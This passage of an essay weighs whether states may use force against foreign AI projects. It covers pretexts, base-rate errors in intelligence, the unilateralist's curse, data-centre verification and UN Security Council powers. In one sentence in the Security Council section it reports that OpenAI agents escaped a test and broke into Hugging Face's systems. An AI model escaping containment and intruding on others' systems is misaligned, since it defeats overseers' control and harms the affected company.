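Philosophers distinguish an intention, which is what someone sets out to do, from a motive, which is why they want to do it. John Stuart Mill argued that a person who saves someone from drowning does the right thing even if his only motive is the hope of being paid. The legal philosopher Fernando Tesón defended the Iraq war against Roth in a similar way in the Carnegie Council's *Ending Tyranny in Iraq* (2005). He argued that what mattered was that the war had removed a dictator.

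Under the 2001 commission's test of right intention, a state may have selfish motives as long as the humanitarian one comes first. *Humanitarian Intervention and Disinterestedness* (2007) calls this a "hierarchy of motives". The philosopher Frances Kamm proposes a less demanding standard, under which a state that fights for a bad reason may still act permissibly if it knows that the war will achieve a just aim and would not fight otherwise.

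This seems right when the rescue is the whole act, because it would be cruel to leave people to die until someone with purer motives arrived. But Mill also considered a tyrant who saves a drowning enemy in order to torture him, and argued that this rescue is only the first step of a different act. A government that destroys a rival's AI project in order to finish its own is acting much like that tyrant. The strike removes one danger, but whether it makes anyone safer depends on what the government does next, and its motive is the best guide to that.

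### Signs of a pretext

Outsiders cannot observe a government's motives, so they have to judge by its conduct. A refusal to let anyone check the facts is a bad sign. In 2003 the invasion of Iraq cut short the work of UN inspectors, who wanted several more months. Governments sometimes have honest reasons for secrecy, such as protecting a spy, so refusing to admit neutral observers is more suspicious than refusing to publish intelligence. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice treated a failure to report to the Security Council as possible evidence that a state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence. By that standard, anonymous sabotage looks suspect from the start, because a state that hides its role does not report it.

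Shifting reasons are weaker evidence of a pretext, because most governments have several reasons for a war and emphasize different ones to different audiences. In Project Syndicate, Singer and Pawnday called the American justifications for the 2026 war on Iran "inconsistent and shifting", but the shifts could reflect confusion as much as concealment. A shift is more suspicious when the first reason has been discredited and the policy continues unchanged, as in Iraq.

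It is also suspicious when the means don't fit the stated aim. Russia's advance on Kyiv was hard to explain as a rescue of the Donbas. But NATO's high-altitude bombing didn't fit its aim in Kosovo either, probably because member governments did not want to lose pilots.

What an attacker keeps afterwards may be the clearest sign of its motive, though this evidence comes too late to prevent the attack. Russia kept Crimea, whereas the United States did not annex any part of Iraq, and American companies won only a small share of the oil contracts that Iraq auctioned in 2009. This counts against the theory that the United States invaded to take the oil, although it could have invaded for that reason and failed.

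### When both motives predict the same strike

Suppose the United States destroyed a Chinese data centre and said it was protecting humanity from a system that nobody could control. The strike would be fully consistent with that aim, but it would also give American companies a commercial lead and the American armed forces a military one. A government that cared only about safety or one that cared only about beating China could have ordered it, so observers could infer almost nothing about the motive from the strike alone.

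An attacker's conduct is evidence of its motive only if that conduct is more likely under one motive than another. Suppose an observer thinks rivalry is four times as likely as safety to be the attacker's main motive. The attacker then halts its own comparable work, which the observer thinks a government concerned with safety is eight times as likely to do as one concerned with rivalry. The observer should now think safety is twice as likely as rivalry to be the main motive.

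A government that halted its own project would give better evidence of its motive by doing so before the strike, because it would be giving up the advantage that others suspected it of wanting. If it stopped afterwards, with its rival a year behind, it could pause for several months and still win. Outsiders would also need to verify the halt, and inspectors from countries friendly to the target would be more convincing than inspectors from the attacker's allies.

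Sharing evidence is a weaker test of motive, because the project may really be dangerous even if the attacker mainly wants to beat a rival. A government concerned only with rivalry would also publish proof of the danger if it had any. But refusing to show the evidence to anyone, even in confidence, would suggest that the case was weak or that safety was not the real concern.

The attacker's terms reveal more about its motive. If it fears a loss of control, it should be willing to leave the project alone once independent engineers have found it safe, or to help make it safe. If it fears losing the race, it would worry just as much about a safe Chinese superintelligence and would demand that China stop altogether. What the attacker does with the technology is also evidence of its motive. If a government took CNAS's advice about stealing Chinese AGI technology and copied a model before destroying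 the computers, it could hardly claim that it wanted nobody to have such a system.

A government that followed Hendrycks and colleagues and openly said it feared domination would not be using a pretext, but it could no longer claim to act for everyone.

The motives are easier to separate in the weak-state case, where the project may not threaten the attacker's lead. Even there, the leading states might want to keep newcomers out. In the great-power case, the attacker has the most to gain and the least reason to fear being held to account. An article from DAWN, a group that promotes human rights in the Middle East, warns that states powerful enough to escape accountability are very likely to use the protection of civilians as a pretext. Others could reasonably presume that rivalry was the main motive until the attacker had halted its own work and let them verify the halt.

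Even if an attacker verifiably halted its own AI project, that would show only that it was sincere. It could still be wrong about the project it destroyed, just as many officials sincerely but wrongly believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

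## How much evidence should be needed against a danger that has not yet appeared?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. According to the report, which had circulated in the armed forces, the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were in the air and an armed team was preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the evidence and called off the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

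An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026) adds in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like ordinary intelligence work. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the episode "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, and the Pentagon did not comment.

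Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone was looking for a pretext. Officials could catch the error because it concerned what a ship was carrying at the time, and they could re-examine the evidence. A government that wants to destroy an AI project has to judge what the project will do later, and much of the evidence for that does not exist yet.

### Five problems with prevention

In 2014 Roland Paris, a political scientist at the University of Ottawa, argued that preventive humanitarian intervention has five built-in problems that more political will would not remove. He summarized them that year in *Is It Possible to Meet ‘The Responsibility to Protect’?*, published in The Washington Post.

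What Paris called the mixed-motives problem is that an intervention draws its legitimacy from an unselfish aim, but governments usually act partly out of self-interest, and those with no interests at stake may give up before the job is done. The counterfactual problem is that the main evidence of success is an atrocity that did not happen, so defenders have to ask people to imagine it. The problem of conspicuous harm is that people can see the damage the intervention itself does, and it looks worse because the interveners promised to prevent harm.

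The end-state problem arises once the killing has stopped. Interveners then need a way to leave, and creating one takes more than stopping a massacre, so their mandate tends to grow, as NATO's did in Libya. Finally, outsiders stay out of some crises, sometimes because force would do more harm than good, and this inconsistency makes the doctrine look arbitrary.

Paris concluded that governments discredit the responsibility to protect both when they use force in its name and when they don't. In *The R2P Is Dead, Long Live the R2P*, the British scholar David Chandler (2015) had "no doubt" that Paris was right about these dilemmas but questioned whether they were a new discovery. Mixed motives and growing aims do affect most wars, but the counterfactual problem is more specific to prevention and gets worse the earlier an intervener acts.

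It also distorts what people learn. The genocide in Rwanda showed what can happen when other countries stay out, and the memory of it helped to win support for later interventions. If governments leave a dangerous AI project alone, either nothing happens and the sceptics seem to have been right, or a catastrophe comes and there may be nobody left to learn from it. Almost all the mistakes that anyone could study afterwards would therefore be mistaken uses of force. Advocates of force can fairly complain that this record would be biased against them.

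### When success leaves nothing to see

Suppose a government thinks a foreign AI project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the project runs safely for years, people learn that the fear was probably mistaken. If the government destroys it, no catastrophe follows whether or not the strike was necessary, so the estimate stays at 10 per cent.

In the early 1960s American officials feared that a nuclear-armed China would be far more aggressive, but they decided not to attack its nuclear programme. China tested a bomb in 1964 and has never used one in war. If the Americans had bombed the test site, they could now cite sixty years without a Chinese nuclear attack as proof that they were right, and nobody could refute them. The case shows how a needless strike could look justified in hindsight, though one case does not show that such fears are usually wrong.

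Weather forecasters improve because they find out the next day whether it rained. An agency that chose targets for preventive strikes could be wrong ten times in a row and still appear to have been right every time, because no one would see whether the targets would have become dangerous. Historians can sometimes correct such mistaken judgments, but for Israel's raid on Osirak that took thirty years.

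If three similar projects later finished without trouble, the strike on a fourth would look unnecessary. The attacker could also test the quality of its intelligence by writing down before the strike what it expected investigators to find in the ruins.

Meanwhile, the harm from using force would be obvious. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that American forces in the 2026 war on Iran missed a note saying that one of their targets was a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Photographs of a bombed school will move people more than an estimate of risk, and that can make the public too reluctant to use force. But the children's deaths are certain, and the estimate may come from people whose forecasts nobody has ever been able to check.

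### What can outsiders observe?

The size of a large AI project is fairly easy to observe. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) measure a data centre by how many H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would match its computing power. They find that analysts can spot most sites above about 10,000 H100s on satellite images. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container. In one test they cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones.

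Those figures assume that nobody is hiding anything. If a government is hiding chips, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Sales records narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. Smuggling makes the records less reliable. Epoch AI describes an American case in which prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, which then went to China.

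*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that underwater data centres would be hard to find with its satellite methods. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds it unclear whether anyone could build them large enough for frontier training. A more likely difficulty is that better algorithms will let developers do dangerous work with fewer chips. Research on algorithms needs no large building, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, some of them aimed at covert projects.

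Even if outsiders find a data centre, they may not know what it is for. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run thousands of automated researchers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be hard to tell these uses apart by measuring power consumption if the owner was trying to disguise them. They also describe the science of testing AI models as immature, so inspectors with full access might still be unable to tell whether a system was safe. Spies or defecting engineers could report that a project was ignoring warnings. Such reports would be much better evidence of danger than the size of the data centre, but they would not prove that a catastrophe would follow.

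*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. But such verification depends largely on access that the inspected states provide, so outsiders will have the best evidence about states that cooperate, which they have the least reason to attack.

A refusal to cooperate does not prove guilt. In early 1963, according to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year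 did not ban underground tests.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even when intelligence is good, most of its warnings can be false if the danger is rare. Suppose there are 1,000 suspected AI sites, of which 50, or 5 per cent, are truly dangerous. Intelligence agencies flag 90 per cent of the dangerous sites and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the rest. They therefore flag 45 dangerous sites and 95 harmless ones, so only about 32 per cent of the flagged sites are dangerous. A government that bombed every flagged site would destroy 95 harmless projects and miss five dangerous ones.

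A 90 per cent detection rate means that the method flags 90 per cent of dangerous sites, but a minister may easily take it to mean that a flagged site is 90 per cent likely to be dangerous. The two figures would match only if half the suspected sites were dangerous to begin with, perhaps because a defector had led the agencies to each one. In a broad search, the share of dangerous sites could be far below 5 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If one site in 1,000 were dangerous, fewer than 1 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

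A second source helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. In the example with 50 dangerous sites, two independent and equally good sources would both flag about 40 dangerous sites and 10 harmless ones, so about 81 per cent of the sites flagged twice would be dangerous. But two reports are not independent if both repeat the same informant. The analyst who used AI twice on the Chinese ship produced a more official-looking document without adding evidence about the cargo.

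The agencies would have to guess all these numbers for superintelligence. Nuclear inspectors know what enriched uranium looks like and can test their instruments on it. But nobody has observed a project that lost control of a superintelligence, so nobody can measure how often such projects occur or how reliably spies would recognize one.

### Five states and one strike

The risk of a mistaken strike grows when several governments can each decide alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses cases where any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. A harmful action will therefore be taken if even one member overestimates its value enough to think it beneficial. This can happen even though everyone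 in the model wants what is best for all.

Suppose five states are considering a strike whose true net value to the world is −1 on some scale. Each state estimates this value with an independent error that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A state strikes by mistake if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that all five refrain is 0.84⁵, or about 42 per cent, so the chance that at least one strikes is about 58 per cent. The table compares this with other ways of deciding, and with a strike whose true value is +1.

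| Who must favour the strike | Chance that it happens if its value is −1 | Chance that it happens if its value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| One given state | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of the five | 58% | More than 99.9% |
| A majority | 3% | 97% |
| All five | About 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote does well in both cases. Unanimity, which the veto requires of the Security Council's permanent members, prevents almost every harmful strike but blocks more than half of the useful ones. Covert sabotage makes the curse worse, because more states can write malicious code than can bomb a distant country. If ten states can act alone, the chance of a harmful strike rises to 82 per cent.

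States that cannot hold a vote can still correct for the unilateralist's curse. A government that favours a strike should consider that being the only one to do so would suggest it had overestimated the strike's value. In one version of the model, where harmful and useful actions are equally likely beforehand, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four states should act only if it estimates the action's value to be above 1, rather than above zero.

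These results depend on independent errors, and allies often share intelligence. If all five states rely on the same report, any error in it will mislead them all, and the chance of a harmful strike is 16 per cent under every rule in the table. That is better than 58 per cent, but a majority vote no longer gives any protection. In 2003 several countries' intelligence agencies wrongly suspected Iraq of hiding weapons, so their agreement proved little. Agencies that used the same AI model to analyse intelligence could also make the same mistakes.

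Sharing evidence works much better when each state has gathered its own. If the five states averaged their independent estimates, the standard deviation of the error would fall from 1 to about 0.45, and they would approve the harmful strike only about 1 per cent of the time. Allies should therefore show one another their raw evidence and where it came from, not just their conclusions. Governments may be reluctant to do this because it could expose their spies.

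*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone sometimes turns out well, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may favour mavericks. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. India's intervention in East Pakistan in 1971 is a closer parallel to stopping AI development by force. The UN General Assembly voted 104 to 11 for a ceasefire and troop withdrawal, but India fought on and ended a campaign of mass killing. Following the majority would have produced the wrong result. But the killing had been going on for months and millions of refugees had already reached India, so its government was not relying on a forecast.

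The model also does not specify who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues note a moral case for including everyone the action would affect. A vote among the states most able to attack an AI project would leave out most of the people they claimed to be protecting, and some of those states have rival projects of their own.

### Is a small chance of extinction enough?

Some people believe that extinction would be so bad that even weak evidence justifies force. About eight billion people are alive, so a strike that lowered the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives on average. Bombing a data centre would probably kill far fewer. Counting future generations makes the benefit much higher. Some AI developers think the risk is far greater than a hundredth of a percentage point. An Anthropic employee said publicly in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing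 all humans within a decade was above 10 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

The argument is right that nobody should demand proof of a danger that might leave no survivors. But a strike can also cause a catastrophe, and even a small chance of that counts. If the strike had a 1 in 5,000 chance of starting a nuclear war that killed half of humanity, it would kill 800,000 people on average, which would cancel the whole benefit. Nobody can estimate either risk that precisely. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that the mistake over the Chinese ship could have led to human extinction. That would have required a long and unlikely chain of events after the boarding, but people who want governments to act on small chances of extinction cannot dismiss this one for being small.

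This reply is less convincing in the weak-state case, since a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally could not start such a war. The calculation may then favour a strike even if the danger is quite unlikely. But in both cases, any frightened government could use the same argument. If a 10 per cent risk were enough, China could claim a right to bomb American data centres on the word of an American AI researcher. A government that feared a foreign laboratory might create a deadly virus could claim a right to bomb the laboratory. Defenders may answer that only reasonable fears count, but weak evidence makes it hard to tell reasonable fears from unreasonable ones.

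A lower standard of proof also makes the unilateralist's curse worse. Suppose dread of extinction led each of the five states to strike whenever its estimate was above −1 instead of above zero. Each would then have a 50 per cent chance of launching the harmful strike, and the chance that at least one struck would be 97 per cent. They would also be counting the risk of extinction twice, because their estimates of the strike's value already included it.

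The evidence a government needs should depend on how much harm its response could do and whether that harm could be undone. A 1 per cent chance of extinction is more than enough to justify demanding inspections, cutting off chip sales and halting similar work at home. Destroying a project should require evidence about that particular project, drawn from sources independent of one another and examined by someone other than the attacker.

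Checking all this takes time, and governments would have little if AI systems could design a superintelligence within days. Governments would make fewer mistakes if they had agreed before the crisis who would examine the evidence.

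## Could the UN or another existing body authorize such force?

The UN Security Council could lawfully authorize an attack on an AI project if no permanent member vetoed it. No other existing body clearly has that power. The General Assembly can only recommend force, regional organizations need the Council's permission to use force against a state that does not consent, and governments gain no new legal rights by forming a coalition.

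### What counts as a threat to the peace?

Before the Security Council can order sanctions or authorize force, Article 39 of the Charter requires it to find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can make this finding even if the target has broken no law. The danger need not be imminent either, so the distinction between pre-emptive and preventive force, which is so important for self-defence, hardly matters here. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in a state's domestic affairs, except through these enforcement measures.

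The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has interpreted the phrase broadly. ASIL's *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations* cites the resolutions on Somalia, Bosnia and Haiti in the early 1990s as prominent and controversial examples. In Somalia the Council treated the scale of the suffering as a threat in itself, and in Haiti it authorized an invasion to restore an elected president. In 2014 it found that the unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security (Security Council Report's *S/RES/2177*). The Global Observatory described this as another step towards a broader idea of "human security". Since the spread of a virus, which has no army or intentions, qualified as a threat, an AI system that nobody controls could surely qualify too.

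The wording of a Security Council finding can determine whether the Council may authorize force. When COVID-19 spread in 2020, the Council took more than three months to respond, largely because the United States and China disagreed about whether to mention the World Health Organization. It then declared the pandemic "likely to endanger" international peace and security. Pobjie (2021) distinguishes this wording from a "threat to the peace", the phrase in Article 39 that allows the Council to act under Chapter VII. ESIL's *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19* explains that the Council had only made a recommendation under Chapter VI, which concerns peaceful settlement, and that few warring parties heeded its demand for a ceasefire. A resolution calling superintelligence a danger to international security might likewise bring the Council no closer to authorizing force.

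Dangerous technology is closer to the Security Council's usual work than disease is. In 2004 the Council found that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was a threat to the peace, and ordered every state to pass laws keeping these weapons from terrorists. In 2006 it ordered North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons and Iran to stop enriching uranium, and imposed sanctions on both. But it has never authorized force solely to stop a weapons programme. China and Russia insisted that the North Korean resolution cite Article 41, which covers only measures that don't involve force.

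### The 2004 Panel's advice

After the invasion of Iraq, Kofi Annan warned the General Assembly about states that claimed a right to act "unilaterally, or in ad hoc coalitions". Gareth Evans quoted the warning in his speech *When is it right to fight?* while serving on the High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, which Annan had appointed to rethink collective security. The panel's report, *A More Secure World* (2004), counted infectious disease and the spread of weapons among the main threats to security, alongside war.

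Reuters' *UN Panel Proposes New Criteria for Using Force* (2004) reported that the panel would expand the criteria for using force but still require the Security Council's approval. Preventive force would need that approval however good the arguments for it, but self-defence against an imminent attack would not. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues* missed this distinction and reported that the Council would decide on pre-emptive self-defence as well.

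The panel gave two reasons for taking preventive cases to the Council. First, a danger that is not imminent leaves time, if the Council refuses, to try persuasion, deterrence and containment, and to ask again. Second, the panel warned against letting states act without the Council in a world full of perceived threats, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

The first reason is stronger for nuclear weapons than for superintelligence. Other states can deter a government that has built a bomb, but perhaps not a system that has escaped its makers, so the months after a refusal to authorize force could be the last chance to act. The second reason is at least as strong for AI, because the United States and China would each gain a right to attack the other.

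Most participants in a discussion reported by the Stanley Center, an American foundation, thought that anyone taking preventive action had a special burden to win multilateral authorization, and that Chapter VII of the UN Charter seemed designed for "gathering storms". A critic at the Hoover Institution objected that the panel assumed right-thinking people everywhere would recognize the same threats. The Security Council's members do not agree on the threats from AI.

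### What the Council heard in 2026

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024 (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). Four of its members issued a joint statement on AI at the end of 2025 (Pytlak, *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*). On 23 September 2026, France convened the first Council meeting to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. The meeting followed a summer of incidents, including one in July in which AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026).

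Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told ambassadors that the dangers were "real and imminent" and that no member could contain them alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity.

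Their requests were much milder than their warnings. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio wanted a shared system for reporting AI incidents and agreements to promote safe designs. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify compliance.

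France argued that AI falls within the Security Council's remit because it makes dangerous expertise in computing, biology and chemistry easier to obtain (Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). Liberia's representative agreed, saying that any technology that affects war and sovereignty is "squarely within the purview of the Council" (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026)).

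The great powers were further apart. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump had just called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). According to Xinhua, Russia's deputy representative wanted humans to keep control of AI but said each state should decide on its own controls. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and wanted AI to remain a shared asset. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

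The Council returned to the subject on 24 November, in a debate on technology and conflict. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told members they had a special duty to keep competition over technology from destabilizing international peace (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He asked for common baselines for frontier AI, shared methods of verifying risks, and independent oversight.

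Fu Cong said that AI must always stay under human control, but he also opposed using a technological lead to violate another state's sovereignty, Xinhua reported. He added that governments under time pressure should leave enough room for diplomacy. An American strike on a Chinese data centre would clearly be the kind of act he opposes, and he could object to a strike on a small country for the same reason.

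### What could the Council do now?

Two weeks before the September meeting, New York University's Center on International Cooperation examined the Council's readiness in *Aware but Unwired*. The paper concludes that members have barely worked out what AI means for findings under Article 39 and lack structured access to technical expertise, and that the permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated body. An informal group of experts on technology has since begun meeting, on 18 November (Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026)). It might help members understand a suspicious project, but it cannot make the permanent members agree.

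International law would allow the Security Council to stop a project in a weak state. The Council could declare the project a threat to the peace, order the government to stop it, ban chip sales to the country and demand inspections. If the government refused, the Council could authorize states to destroy a named site, and set the limits it left out of the Libya mandate. The United States and China both have an interest in stopping a newcomer, and neither would have to accept any limit on itself.

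American diplomats would still have to explain why a small country's project threatens the peace when their own government doesn't consider worries about controlling AI a reason to slow down at home. Russia and China would very probably want to try sanctions first, and a target with a permanent member as its patron would be protected by that member's veto. Sanctions are a realistic prospect, but force is a remote one unless an earlier disaster had frightened all five permanent members.

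The Security Council can do almost nothing against a great power. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only in votes on peaceful settlement, so the United States or China could veto any Chapter VII measure against itself, including sanctions. Neither can veto a meeting, because calling one is a procedural decision that needs only nine votes, so the other members could present evidence about an American or Chinese project in public. That might embarrass the government but would not stop the project.

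An expert group convened by the InterAction Council, an association of former heads of government, was more hopeful about the Charter system in general. The Council's *Justifiable Cases of Military Intervention* rejects doctrines of preventive war and argues that the existing rules can cope with new dangers if the great powers cooperate. That is probably right, but if the United States and China were cooperating on AI, there would be no need to use force against either. So far they have reached only a narrow deal on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation distinguishes from the UN's slower and more inclusive work.

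### Proposals to restrain the veto

Abolishing the veto would require a Charter amendment ratified by all five permanent members. The 2004 panel saw no practical way to change their powers. It asked them to promise not to use the veto in cases of genocide or large-scale human rights abuse. It also suggested "indicative" votes, in which members would declare their positions publicly before the binding vote. The 2005 summit adopted neither idea.

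Governments tried again in 2015 to limit the veto. France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members voluntarily give it up in cases of mass atrocity. A separate code of conduct, promoted by Liechtenstein, commits states not to vote against credible draft resolutions meant to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. More than 120 countries have signed it, including France and Britain, but not the United States, Russia or China. Since April 2022 the General Assembly has also held a debate after every veto. This obliges governments to defend their vetoes in public, but it did not prevent vetoes over Gaza and Sudan.

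None of these pledges covers AI, because reckless engineering is not an atrocity crime.

One device has done more than publicity to limit the veto. When the Security Council endorsed the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015, it arranged for the old UN sanctions to return thirty days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so none could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China called this invalid and refused to recognize it.

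The Council could write a similar clause into a resolution on a weak state's AI project. But the permanent members would have to agree to it beforehand, and they are unlikely to accept a clause that might be used against them or that would make force automatic.

### The General Assembly

When the Korean War began in 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council, so the Council was able to recommend military help for South Korea. After the Soviet delegate returned and began casting vetoes, the United States persuaded the General Assembly to adopt the "Uniting for Peace" resolution. Under this resolution, if a veto prevents the Council from acting, nine of its members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session of the Assembly. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures, normally by a two-thirds majority.

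The General Assembly's Uniting for Peace resolution mentions armed force only "in the case of a breach of the peace or act of aggression". An AI project under construction is at most a threat to the peace, so the resolution does not clearly allow the Assembly to recommend bombing it. The International Court of Justice also advised in 1962 that coercive action belongs to the Security Council. Some lawyers believe that an Assembly recommendation could still make force lawful, but the more common view is that it cannot override the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. The Assembly would have a stronger legal basis for recommending sanctions or an export ban.

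The response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows what the procedure can do. On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a Council resolution on the invasion. Two days later, the Council called an emergency session of the Assembly through a procedural vote, which Russia could not veto. On 2 March the Assembly demanded by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions, that Russia withdraw. Russia did not withdraw, but the vote helped Ukraine's supporters show that they were not just a Western bloc, and it somewhat damaged Russia's standing.

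A similar General Assembly vote might be the best available evidence of how the world regarded a dangerous AI project. If the target were a great power, it would be the only formal UN verdict the target could not veto. But most of the Assembly's members belong to the Group of 77, which rejected humanitarian intervention after Kosovo. They would be far more likely to call for a halt to dangerous work everywhere than to recommend attacking a fellow member.

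### Regional bodies and approval afterwards

Article 53 of the Charter forbids regional organizations to take enforcement action without the Council's authorization, but the Council has sometimes accepted such action after it began.

In August 1990, during Liberia's civil war, a Nigerian-led force from the Economic Community of West African States landed in the capital, Monrovia. The president had asked for help, but he had lost control of most of the country, so it was unclear whether he could still consent on its behalf. The UN Security Council had not authorized the force. It commended the effort in January 1991 and again in November 1992, when it imposed an arms embargo. Some lawyers treat these commendations as authorization after the fact, although the Council never said it was approving an enforcement action.

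Permanent members could easily praise the West Africans because none of them had much at stake in Liberia and the state had visibly collapsed. They would have much more at stake in an attack on an AI project. The intervention also had mixed results. The force kept the rebel leader Charles Taylor out of Monrovia, but some of its troops looted, the war went on until 1996, and Taylor won the presidency the next year.

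Article 4(h) of the African Union's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act of 2000, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, if its assembly of heads of state decides to. Members accept this when they join, so an intervention under the article has a kind of advance consent that NATO lacked in Kosovo. In 2005 the Union accepted that it would need the UN Security Council's approval, but argued that in an emergency the approval could come afterwards.

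The Union has never used Article 4(h). In December 2015 its peace and security council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi and threatened to invoke the article if the government refused the troops. Burundi refused, and the heads of state decided in January 2016 not to send them. African leaders were evidently reluctant to override another African government, even under a rule they had all accepted. They would have to amend the article before using it against an AI project, and it would still apply only to African states.

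The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a regional precedent closer to the great-power case. After the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, the Organization of American States approved a naval "quarantine" to stop further deliveries, with no votes against. American lawyers relied on that approval rather than claiming self-defence, partly because they did not want to give other governments a loose standard for pre-emptive attack. Their legal argument was weak because the Security Council had not authorized the quarantine. Regional support made it easier to defend in public, but a bargain with Moscow, including a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, ended the crisis.

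NATO's approval of a strike on a Chinese project would show only that America's allies supported it.

A coalition formed to stop dangerous AI development would be authorizing its own use of force, as NATO did over Kosovo. It can do much without anyone else's permission, such as withholding chips or searching its own ports, and needs Security Council authorization only for military action such as bombing.

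### What does the Council's approval add?

Security Council authorization makes force lawful, and many governments will not take part without it. In July 2003 India declined an American request to send troops to Iraq but said it could consider doing so under an explicit UN mandate. Unlike a court, however, the Council has no duty to treat like cases alike, and its members trade votes. In July 1994 it approved the invasion of Haiti ten days after it had welcomed Russian-led peacekeepers in Georgia, and diplomats widely regarded the two decisions as a deal.

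In 2005 the political scientist Erik Voeten tried to explain why acting without the Council's approval still harms governments. He argued that governments and their citizens look to the Council for political reassurance about a war's consequences, not for an independent judgement of whether the war is right. Voeten described the Council as a pact among powerful states on the limits of force, especially American force. On his account, other governments take approval as a sign that an operation stays within those limits, and refusal as a shared signal that it may be time to resist.

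His account explains why governments value the approval of such an unrepresentative body, and it fits AI rather well. If the Council authorized a strike on a weak state's project, China would have some assurance that the strike was not a first step against its own. In the great-power case, the attacker could infer from a failure to get authorization that the target regards the strike as intolerable, but it ought to know that already. A pact among the powerful can also protect their common interest in keeping others weak.

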